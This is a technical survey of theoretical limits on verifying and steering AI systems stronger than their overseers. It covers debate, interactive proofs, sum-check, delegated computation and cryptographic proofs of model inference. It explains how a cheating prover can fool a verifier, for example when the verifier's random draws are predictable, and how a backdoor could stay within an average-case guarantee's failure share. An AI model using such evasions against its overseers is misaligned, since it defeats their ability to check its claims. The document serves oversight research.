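# Theoretical limits on verifying and steering systems more capable than their overseers

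## The problem of a weak overseer and a strong system

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its overseers cannot do themselves, or that would take them more time or money than anyone would spend. The problem already arises in training, when someone has to tell the system which of its outputs were good. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long legal contracts. A contract is correct only if every passage in it is, so a lawyer has to read the whole document carefully to produce one training label. In other cases, more time would not help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that a spectator cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, without being about as strong a player.

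Since the mid-1980s, cryptographers and complexity theorists have studied an abstract form of the problem, in which a strong but untrusted prover makes a claim and a weak but trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied this framework to AI training by proposing that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now funds such research through its Alignment Project. In its agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI asks when methods for supervising stronger systems come with provable guarantees and when such guarantees are impossible. The agenda's open problems include designing better debate protocols and detecting backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only on rare trigger inputs. A companion agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, covers what a model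 could conceal in its outputs.

### An answer, a computation, a system

To verify a single answer, an overseer might ask a model a question, hear its argument, ask follow-up questions and then decide whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this person as a verifier who can make mistakes when carrying out a check. The guarantees therefore depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly, and both rates must be supplied for each application.

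In a long computation, the overseer could do any single step but not all of them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that goes through hundreds of pages of company records and returns a yes or no for each law the company may have broken. The overseer can't tell from these answers alone whether the model did the work or guessed. The overseer wants assurance that a fixed procedure, applied to these records, gives these answers, and wants it with far less computation than rerunning the procedure would take. Such assurance covers only the execution, so a correctly executed procedure passes the check even if it is a poor way to find violations.

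The most ambitious goal is to verify a whole system, including how it will behave on every input it may ever receive. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson points out that the classical theorems apply only to mathematical statements, and nobody has a mathematical statement of "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suspects that writing one is most of the problem.

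Steering a system requires more than verifying it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference using a function *f* that gives the right action for every state of the world but that the overseer cannot compute. The overseer needs both a way to check that a trained model computes *f* and a training process that teaches the model *f*. Lechner and colleagues find that the literature has largely ignored the training process. Even if a theorem proves that an honest strategy wins a certain game before a certain judge, a model in training may never find that strategy.

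### Why checking can be easier than finding

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size *n* of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is far faster. At *n* = 1000, the school method needs about a million steps, while a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates would take longer than the lifetime of any star. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that the distinction is crude, because an algorithm with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one with *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any input of realistic size. Theorists keep it because it has matched practical experience so often, and because a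 polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1, which Euclid's algorithm does with a number of divisions proportional to the number of digits.

**NP** is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time check can confirm. The standard example is a logic formula:

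(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b* or not *c*) and (*a* or not *b* or not *c*)

The formula is true when *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false, because each bracket then contains at least one true item. A choice of true or false for each letter that makes the whole formula true is called a satisfying assignment, and 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether one exists for formulas with three items per bracket. Three letters allow only eight assignments, but three hundred allow about 10⁹⁰, and no known method finds a satisfying one in polynomial time for every satisfiable formula. Checking a proposed assignment still takes a single pass through the formula. The basic hope of the subject is that a verifier can check a prover's answer easily even when the prover needed an enormous search to find it.

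In **coNP**, the counterpart of NP, every "no" answer has a short certificate. One example is the question of whether a formula is true under *all* assignments. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a kind of certificate for "yes" that is always short. This asymmetry matters for verifying whole systems. A prover can show that some input makes a neural network misbehave by exhibiting the input. An overseer would rather have proof that no such input exists, which is a coNP-type claim.

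**PSPACE** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether a statement that alternates "for every" with "there is" is true. For example, "for every *a* there is a *b* such that (*a* or *b*)" is true because *b* can always be set to true. A statement with many alternations can be treated as a game in which one player picks the values for "there is" and an opponent picks the values for "for every". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a version of Go on an *n* × *n* board, stopped after *n*² rounds, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. A winning strategy must contain a reply to every possible line of play, which makes it far too long to hand over as a certificate.

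P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Whether P and NP differ was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the blog Computational Complexity. He is convinced that they differ but expects no proof in his lifetime.

Irving and colleagues matched these classes to kinds of supervision. When people can perform a task, a model can learn from their examples, which corresponds to P. When people can only recognise success, as with a robot's backflip, a model can learn from their judgements, which corresponds to NP. For harder tasks, people need help to see the flaws in an answer, then the flaws in those criticisms, and so on. A debate of polynomial length extends this to PSPACE. They called these correspondences "analogies only". They argued that a judge's limits need not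 be the bottleneck, though they did not expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE.

Problems can be compared using reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, 3-SAT reduces to the problem of picking *k* points in a network so that no link joins any two of them. The network has a triangle for each bracket of the formula, with one corner per item, and a link between any two corners that contradict each other, such as *a* and not *a*. If *k* is the number of brackets, a valid choice takes exactly one corner from each triangle, and making the chosen items true satisfies the formula. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT and tens of thousands of other problems are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one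 of them would yield polynomial-time methods for all the others.

### What a guarantee consists of

A protocol between a prover and a verifier has two properties. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever a cheating prover tries. In the 3-SAT example both hold without error, because a satisfying assignment passes and nothing the prover could send for an unsatisfiable formula would pass. Most protocols allow some error. Under the main theorem of Guan and colleagues, a cheating prover can succeed with probability up to 1/3. A verifier who runs such a protocol twenty times with fresh random choices, and accepts only if every run passes, cuts that probability to about one in 3.5 billion.

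Soundness is *statistical* if it holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, and *computational* if it holds only against provers with limited computing power. For example, suppose the prover must fix a long document in advance by sending a short fingerprint of it. Many documents share each fingerprint, so an unlimited prover could swap in another one later, but a limited prover could not, provided that finding two documents with the same fingerprint is infeasible.

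Many tasks an overseer cares about depend on something nobody can write down as a program, such as a lawyer's opinion of a clause. Theorists represent it as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but that neither party can look into. The oracle may also stand for a large database. Each question the verifier asks it takes money or time, so Chen and colleagues count these questions separately from the verifier's computing steps. In the contract example, the aim is to show the lawyer a handful of passages instead of all of them.

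Computational soundness rests on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that some problem has no efficient solution. In October 2026 AI systems refuted a famous one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve 3-SAT, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The weakest assumption that can support most cryptography is that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large random primes has long been the standard candidate. Computing the product takes moments, but the fastest factoring method known when Aaronson wrote in 2011 took about 2 to the power *n*^(1/3) steps for an *n*-digit number.

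A one-way function must be hard to invert on typical inputs, so worst-case hardness is not enough. *Worst-case* hardness means that every efficient method fails on some input, while *average-case* hardness means that efficient methods fail on most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial because half of all whole numbers are even, so cryptographers use products of two large primes. If one-way functions exist, P and NP differ. Nobody has proved the converse, because the hard instances of NP problems might all be rare ones that no one could reliably generate.

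The guarantee an overseer receives can also be worst-case or average-case. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case guarantee allows failures on a small share of inputs. A system with a backdoor could keep all of its bad behaviour within that share.

### What "more capable" means

A system can outdo its overseer because it has more computation, knows more, works faster, or searches better and finds good candidates the overseer would never have tried. Most of the theorems model only the difference in computation. In the 2018 debate paper, the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge runs in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues assume a weaker honest prover, which also runs in polynomial time, and a verifier that uses much less computation than the prover. These models mostly ignore differences in speed, because complexity theory ignores constant factors.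 A system that works a thousand times faster than its overseer therefore counts as the overseer's equal, although the difference matters when the overseer has only an afternoon to reach a decision.

Lechner and colleagues think that the emphasis on computation is misplaced. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, under which a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with quantum operations can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. Most theorists also expect that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. So even a very advanced AI is unlikely to solve NP-hard problems efficiently in the worst case, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a program seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. An AI's advantage over people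 would then lie mostly in what it has learned.

The thesis is an unproven postulate about physics, but it has held up well under attempts to get around it. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson reviewed proposals ranging from quantum computers to time travel, believed none would work, and argued for treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a basic fact about the world. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) uses the thesis this way, as a reason to consider a physical theory implausible if it would make such problems easy. Recent experience with AI also fits the objection. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI models now find mathematical proofs by themselves, a benefit people once expected from a proof that P = NP. He can think of little besides code-breaking that still requires P = NP.

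The objection doesn't undermine soundness, because a protocol that withstands every possible cheating prover also withstands one whose strength comes from learning. Protocols whose honest prover runs in polynomial time also don't require an AI that solves NP-hard problems. The objection is more serious for completeness, because an honest prover has to produce a proof as well as a correct answer. A model that correctly predicts a protein's shape from regularities in thousands of known structures may be unable to give an argument that a verifier could follow.

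## Interactive proofs with a single prover

A prover can show that a formula is satisfiable by writing down a satisfying assignment. When no short certificate is known, as for the claim that a formula has *no* satisfying assignment, the prover can instead convince a verifier through a conversation. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, contrasted proofs "written down in a book" with proofs "explained in class", where the lecturer has to answer only the questions that come up instead of every possible question in advance. In their definition, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a polynomial-time verifier, who tosses coins to choose the questions and then accepts or rejects. László Babai independently proposed a similar definition the same year. In the usual version, the verifier accepts a true claim from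 an honest prover with probability at least 2/3, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does.

Goldwasser and her co-authors gave an example from modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a fixed number *m* counts. For *m* = 7 the squares are 1, 2 and 4, so 3 is not a square. When *m* has hundreds of digits and unknown factors, nobody knows an efficient way to tell squares from non-squares. To test a prover's claim that *x* is not a square, the verifier secretly picks a random *r* that shares no factor with *m* and tosses a coin, then sends *r*² on heads and *x* times *r*² on tails. If the claim is true, *r*² is a square and *x* times *r*² is not, so a powerful prover can name the result of the toss. If *x* is a square, the verifier sends a random square either way, and the prover can only guess. If the test is repeated twenty times,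 a prover making a false claim passes all twenty rounds with probability about one in a million.

This only works because the verifier both tosses coins and talks to the prover, as Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question and send the whole conversation as one document, so such proofs cover only the problems in NP. If the verifier tosses coins but asks no questions, the prover sends one message and the verifier runs a randomised check on it. Most theorists believe that these proofs also cover only the problems in NP.

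In the example with squares, the prover must not see the coin. Babai's version makes every toss public as soon as it happens. Goldwasser and Sipser later proved the surprising result that public coins are just as powerful, as Babai recounts in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990). The order of events still matters, because the prover must commit to an answer before seeing the next toss.

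### The sum-check protocol

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the sum-check protocol, the most important tool in this area. A prover uses it to convince a verifier that the values of a polynomial *g* in *n* variables sum to *H* over all 2ⁿ inputs made of 0s and 1s. The verifier can't try that many inputs, but the protocol requires it to evaluate *g* at only one point.

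The arithmetic takes place in a finite field *F*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The simplest example is the set of remainders after division by a prime. The protocol relies on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most *d*, agree at no more than *d* points, because their difference has at most *d* roots. In the protocol, *d* is the highest power of any variable in *g*.

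1. The prover sends a polynomial *g*₁(*X*) in one variable. An honest prover obtains it by leaving the first variable of *g* open and summing over all 0/1 values of the others.
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁ has degree at most *d* and that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *H*.
3. The verifier draws a random number *r*₁ from the field and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to defend a new claim, that *g* with its first variable fixed at *r*₁ sums to *g*₁(*r*₁).
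4. The new claim has one variable fewer, and both parties treat it in the same way. After *n* rounds every variable has a random value. The verifier evaluates *g* at that point and accepts only if the result matches the prover's last polynomial.

Thaler illustrates this with *g* = 2*x*³ + *xz* + *yz*, whose sum over the eight inputs is 12. An honest prover first sends 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1, and the verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 to confirm that 1 + 11 = 12. The verifier then draws 2, where this polynomial equals 69. The prover sends 34 + *Y*, and the verifier confirms that 34 + 35 = 69. The verifier next draws 3, where the new polynomial equals 37. The prover sends 16 + 5*Z*, and the verifier confirms that 16 + 21 = 37. The last draw is 6, where the prover's polynomial equals 46. The verifier computes *g*(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts.

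Suppose the prover now claims 13, with arithmetic modulo 101. The honest first message would fail at once, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. So the prover must send a different polynomial, such as 8*X*³ + 3*X* + 1, whose values 1 and 12 add up to 13. The verifier draws 2 again. The false polynomial gives 71 there and the true one 69, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum. The prover sends 34 + 3*Y*, because 34 + 37 = 71. The verifier draws 3, where this polynomial gives 43 and the true one 37. The prover sends 16 + 11*Z*, because 16 + 27 = 43. The verifier's final draw is 6, where this polynomial gives 82. The verifier's own calculation still gives 46, so the verifier rejects.

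The lying prover could have succeeded if the verifier had drawn 0, where the false first polynomial and the true one both equal 1. The prover would then have been left with a true claim and could have finished honestly, and the verifier would have accepted 13. A better strategy for a lying prover is to add 37(*X* − 2)(*X* − 3)(*X* − 4) to the honest first message. Modulo 101, the resulting polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, and it agrees with the honest polynomial at 2, 3 and 4, so the verifier's draw of 2 would have let this prover through. But no false polynomial of degree 3 can agree with the true one at more than three of the 101 points.

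In general, a lying prover escapes detection only if some round's random draw hits a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. The chance of this is at most *d*/|*F*| per round, where |*F*| is the number of elements in the field, and at most *nd*/|*F*| over all *n* rounds. Here the bound is 9/101, or about 9%. (The true limit is 5/101, since *y* and *z* appear only to the first power.) According to Thaler, practical systems use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements, which would make the bound for this example less than one in 10³⁷. The verifier does little work, since it reads at most *d* + 1 numbers in each of the *n* rounds and evaluates *g* once.

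### Proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment

Lund and colleagues first used their method to verify the permanent of a matrix, a quantity defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and far harder to compute. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, then found a more direct route through logic formulas. They wrote 1 for true and 0 for false and translated each logical operation into arithmetic:

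- "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*
- "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*
- "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is the same as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The formula used earlier, (*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b* or not *c*) and (*a* or not *b* or not *c*), turns into a product with one factor per bracket:

(1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)) · (1 − *a*(1 − *b*)*c*) · (1 − (1 − *a*)*bc*)

The product equals 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for every other assignment. Its sum over all eight assignments is the number of satisfying ones, which is 5 because each of the three brackets rules out a different assignment. The sum-check protocol can verify this count. For the final check, the verifier evaluates each bracket at one point and multiplies the results, without expanding the product. At *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 6, for instance, the factors are 11, 25 and 19. These inputs have no logical meaning,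 but the polynomial still has a value there, which the verifier can use to detect a false count.

To show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the prover claims that the sum is 0. The field must then have more than 2ⁿ elements, because in a smaller field the count could wrap around to 0. For example, a formula with exactly 101 satisfying assignments would give 0 modulo 101. With 300 letters and 1,000 items in the brackets, the protocol takes 300 rounds, and a lying prover succeeds with probability at most 1,000 in 2³⁰⁰. So a verifier can confirm a coNP claim through a short conversation.

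This came as a surprise because, as Lund and colleagues recall, theorists had generally believed that interactive proofs were little more powerful than NP. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had even constructed an oracle relative to which coNP has no interactive proofs. According to Babai, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail on 27 November 1989 that several provers who could not communicate with one another could prove the value of a permanent, and by 11 December Nisan, Lund, Fortnow and Howard Karloff had a version with a single prover.

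### From counting to PSPACE

Shamir announced the full result on 26 December. He proved that a polynomial-time verifier with randomness and interaction can check exactly the claims that an algorithm can decide using a polynomial amount of memory. In symbols, IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

Shamir worked with statements that alternate "for every" with "there is". He translated "there is" into a sum over the values 0 and 1, and "for every" into a product over them. The statement is true exactly when the final number is not zero. For example, in "for every *a* there is a *b* such that (*a* or *b*)", the formula in brackets becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. Summing over *b* gives *a* + 1, and multiplying the values of *a* + 1 at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 gives 1 × 2 = 2, so the statement is true. The prover and verifier remove the variables one at a time, as in the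 sum-check protocol, except that for a "for every" the verifier multiplies the two values instead of adding them.

The first obstacle was that each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after fifty products a message could need about 2⁵⁰ coefficients. Shamir prevented this by regularly renaming the variables, so that no variable passes through more than two products. Babai explains that the rewritten statement can be as long as the square of the original length, but the degree stays at most proportional to the original length. The second obstacle was that the final number can have exponentially many digits. The prover therefore starts by naming a prime of manageable size that does not divide that number, and both parties work modulo that prime.

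A polynomial-time verifier interacting with a single prover can only verify problems in PSPACE, whatever protocol they use. An algorithm can go through all the protocol's possible conversations one by one, work out the prover's best strategy and compute how often it succeeds. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, because the algorithm can reuse its memory.

The theorem means that an all-powerful player could prove to a weak one that Black has a forced win in the time-limited version of Go mentioned earlier. The conversation has polynomial length, and the weak player only needs to draw random numbers and do arithmetic.

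### What an overseer gains and what it takes

Soundness in these protocols is statistical. It depends only on how often two polynomials can agree, not on any hardness assumption, so a cheating prover gains nothing from more computing power or better algorithms. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the theorem, and a proof that P = NP would not either.

The overseer needs random numbers that the prover cannot predict. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifier need not trust or even know the prover, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses. A prover who knew in advance that the first draw would be 2 could send the cleverer false polynomial above and get 13 accepted every time. An overseer is exposed to this kind of attack if its random numbers come from a machine that the prover can read or influence.

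Lund and colleagues point out a use of their protocol that comes close to supervising an opaque system. To check the permanent of one matrix, the verifier asks the prover only for permanents of other matrices, so a program that supposedly computes permanents can itself play the prover. The verifier then learns, with high confidence, either that the program's answer for the given matrix is right or that the program gets some matrix wrong, without having to read the code or understand how it works. A program that passes for one matrix may still fail on the next.

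To use an interactive proof, the overseer has to state the claim in precise mathematical terms. Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason the classical results do not carry over directly to AI safety. The verifier in the sum-check protocol must evaluate a polynomial at points such as *a* = 2. A lawyer's opinion of a contract is undefined at such a point, so the theorem fails once the claim depends on human judgement as an oracle.

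In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) try to keep the interaction between verifier and prover without requiring a formal statement. In their example, a trusted but weak AI system questions a stronger one about whether a piece of code matches a description in ordinary language, which they assume is impractical to turn into a formal specification. Their verifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples how to question the prover. For safety-critical uses they would like a bound on the error for the worst input, but machine learning usually minimises the average error. The *nd*/|*F*| bound therefore doesn't carry over to a verifier trained this way, because it holds for every input only when the verifier follows the fixed algorithm it was proved for.

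The other requirement is that the honest prover have enormous computing power. In the sum-check protocol the prover evaluates the polynomial at a number of points proportional to 2ⁿ, which for a formula with 300 letters is more than 10⁹⁰. An AI system that had learned to recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly would still have to send a correct first polynomial. That polynomial depends on sums over 2²⁹⁹ inputs with the first letter set to values like 2, and what the system has learned about satisfiability doesn't give it those sums. An overseer who applied the protocol to such a system would be protected from its false claims but could never accept its true ones. In 1990 Babai listed as an open question whether a substantially weaker prover could handle coNP claims. For computations that take only polynomial time, other protocols let the honest prover run in polynomial time too.

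## Proving that a computation was carried out correctly

A verifier could in principle rerun a polynomial-time computation, so a proof of the result is useful only if checking it takes much less work than rerunning the computation. A protocol is *doubly efficient* if its honest prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier does much less work than the prover. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives such a protocol for a large class of computations. Its soundness is statistical, so it holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

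### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The protocol treats a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two values. The gates form layers, and each layer takes its values from the one before. The *size* of the circuit is the number of gates and its *depth* is the number of layers. The prover and verifier work back from the output to the input, using the sum-check protocol at each layer to turn a claim about that layer into a claim about the one before it. The last claim concerns only the input, which the verifier has.

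For example, if the inputs are 3, 2, 5 and 4, the first layer computes 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 4 = 20, and the second layer adds these to get 26.

1. The prover claims 26 and sends the straight line through the two middle values, 6 + 14*t*, which equals 6 at *t* = 0 and 20 at *t* = 1. The verifier confirms that 6 + 20 = 26 and draws a random *t*, say 3, where the line gives 48.
2. Any point on this line is a weighted sum of the two gate values. At *t* = 3 the weights are −2 and 3, so the prover now has to show that −2 × (3 × 2) + 3 × (5 × 4) = 48. Three more lines join the weights (−2 + 5*b*), the left inputs (3 + 2*b*) and the right inputs (2 + 2*b*). The prover sends their product, 20*b*³ + 42*b*² + 10*b* − 12.
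3. The verifier confirms that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, which are −12 and 60, add up to 48. It then draws *b* = 2, where the polynomial gives 336.
4. The verifier works out the three lines at *b* = 2 from the inputs, gets 8 × 7 × 6 = 336, and accepts.

A prover who claimed 27 would have to send a false line, such as 6 + 15*t*. At *t* = 3 this gives 51 instead of 48, so the prover would have to defend a false claim about the inputs, as a lying prover does in the sum-check protocol. In a deeper circuit, the 7 and the 6 in the last step would be values from another layer of gates, which the verifier could not compute. An extra step merges the claims about these two values into one, because otherwise the number of claims would double at every layer.

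For a circuit of size *S* and depth *d* with an input of length *n*, the honest prover's time is polynomial in *S*, and the verifier's time is *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *d* and log *S*. For a billion gates, log *S* is about 30, so the verifier saves a lot of time if the circuit is shallow, as it is when many processors can share the work. If each step needs the result of the one before, the depth is close to the size and the verifier saves no time.

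The verifier must also know which gates connect to which, and reading the wiring of a billion gates takes about as long as running the circuit. The protocol avoids this when a short program can generate the wiring. For irregular circuits, the verifier can study the wiring before the input arrives, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it can use the results for only one proof. Neural networks have regular wiring because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications. But their weights count as input, and a verifier that reads billions of weights has already done much of the work of running the model once.

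No protocol with a single prover and statistical soundness can verify every computation efficiently. Kalai (2018) explains in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* that everything such a protocol can verify lies in PSPACE, so a verifier cannot save much time on a computation that needs nearly as much memory as time. To cover all computations, cryptographers settled for computational soundness.

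### Committing to a long proof

In the early 1990s, theorists proved that a prover can rewrite any proof in a redundant form that a verifier can check by reading three randomly chosen bits. The check catches a false proof with constant probability, and repeating it raises that probability. But the rewritten proof is at least as long as the computation, so sending it would save the verifier no work. If the prover keeps the proof, a dishonest prover can wait to see which bits the verifier requests and then make up values that pass the check.

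Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint. His protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier chooses the hash function.
2. The prover writes out the checkable proof in blocks, hashes the blocks in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left. The prover sends this last fingerprint, the root.
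3. The verifier sends a few random positions.
4. The prover reveals the blocks at those positions, together with the fingerprints needed to recompute the path from each block to the root.

A proof with a billion blocks needs only about 30 fingerprints per revealed block. The result is a *succinct argument*, where "argument" means that soundness is only computational. To commit to one proof and reveal pieces of another, a prover needs a collision, meaning two strings with the same fingerprint. A single collision can be enough. If each block holds one bit, a prover that finds a block for 0 and a block for 1 with the same fingerprint can build the whole tree from them and then reveal either bit at any position.

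The guarantee therefore assumes that the prover cannot find collisions. An overseer must assume this about a system it doesn't trust, and that system may be better than any human at finding new algorithms. Under this assumption, the method covers every computation, and the verifier's work grows roughly with the length of the input but barely with the length of the computation.

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact. The prover computes the "random" positions by hashing its own root, so the proof becomes a single document that anyone can check. Micali's security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, which returns a fresh random value for every new input. Kalai cautions that some schemes are secure in this idealised setting but insecure with any real hash function.

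She describes another approach that relies on more standard assumptions. It starts from protocols in which the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate. The verifier encrypts each prover's questions under a separate key and sends them all to one machine, which computes the answers without decrypting anything. Others found counterexamples to this method, which cryptographers had expected to be safe because the machine cannot read the questions. The machine can coordinate its answers in ways that reveal nothing about the questions and that separate provers could not match. Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum then designed proofs that remain sound against this coordination.

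Succinct arguments are now in wide practical use, as Chen and colleagues note, and one of the best-known applications is cryptocurrency.

### Proofs for neural networks

To prove what a model computed, a company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which has the same role as Kilian's root. For each output, the company then proves that these weights produce it from the user's prompt. The proof can be *zero-knowledge*, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

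Such proofs work for models with billions of parameters, but they are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. A modern graphics processor runs such a model once in under a second, so producing the proof takes hundreds of times as long as the computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another system, DeepProve, on OpenAI's GPT-2 models from 2019, using ordinary processors and texts of 16 tokens (word pieces). A proof took 104 seconds for the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, and 526 seconds for one with 774 million. An eightfold increase in text length, from 4 to 32 tokens, raised the time only about 1.8 times.

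*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports faster proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These figures cover only the main operations of each model. The proofs also apply to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, because ordinary computer arithmetic with decimals takes a lot of computation to prove.

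Engineers can shorten the wait by splitting up the work. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer, which lets many machines work at once. *Towards Verifiable AI* gives up the full proof. Its prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 6 milliseconds and reveals only those along a path through the network, which the verifier checks in 12 milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker because these values lack the redundancy of Kilian's checkable proofs, so a single false value goes unnoticed unless the verifier happens to check the part of the network where it occurs.

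Proving that a company trained a model as it claims is much harder, because the proof has to cover every update of the weights. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system from 2024 that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Their own system proves something more modest, a model's score on a test:

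1. An auditor fixes the measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word or how often it refuses harmful requests.
2. The company commits to its weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The company proves the score that the committed weights achieve on those texts.

The order stops the company from tuning the model to the test. Proving time also doesn't depend on how long training took. But the auditor learns nothing about the training data or method, and a good score on the chosen texts doesn't rule out bad behaviour on others.

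### From a correct run to a correct answer

A proof of execution shows that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output, but not that the program is good. Suppose a model states that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 51. The right answer is 53, but a proof of the model's run would pass because the model did produce 51. A proof would also pass for a model that gives dangerous advice or contains a backdoor. An overseer can use such a proof to rule out that someone swapped in a cheaper model or altered the output.

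To check that the answer itself is correct, the overseer needs a verifier for the task. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to prove their answers to such a verifier. In their main example, the model gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers, along with two integer coefficients. The verifier multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results. It accepts if the sum equals the claimed answer and divides both inputs. For 212 and 159, the coefficients 1 and −1 work, because 212 − 159 = 53 and 53 divides both numbers. The verifier would reject 51 with any coefficients, because 51 does not divide 212.

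In the general definition, given a fixed verifier *V* and a distribution of inputs, a model is *β-self-proving* if *V* accepts its answer to a randomly drawn input with probability at least *β*. This is an average-case property of the model. The soundness of *V* is a worst-case guarantee that, for every input and every model, *V* accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, so a *β*-self-proving model answers correctly with probability at least *β* − *s*. If training goes badly, *V* will reject many answers, including right ones, but the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and misleads a user is still at most *s*.

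Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted. Doubly efficient protocols help because their honest provers are fast enough to generate the recordings. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, so transcript learning has to come first.

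They tested both on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000. When trained only to answer, the model was right 99.8% of the time. After transcript learning, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. In a separate run, verifier feedback raised the share of answers a model could prove from under half to nearly 80%, but this took over a month on one graphics processor. The best result, 96% of answers proved, came from training on recordings that included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the coefficients. Models trained this way also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the recordings contained, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps shown.

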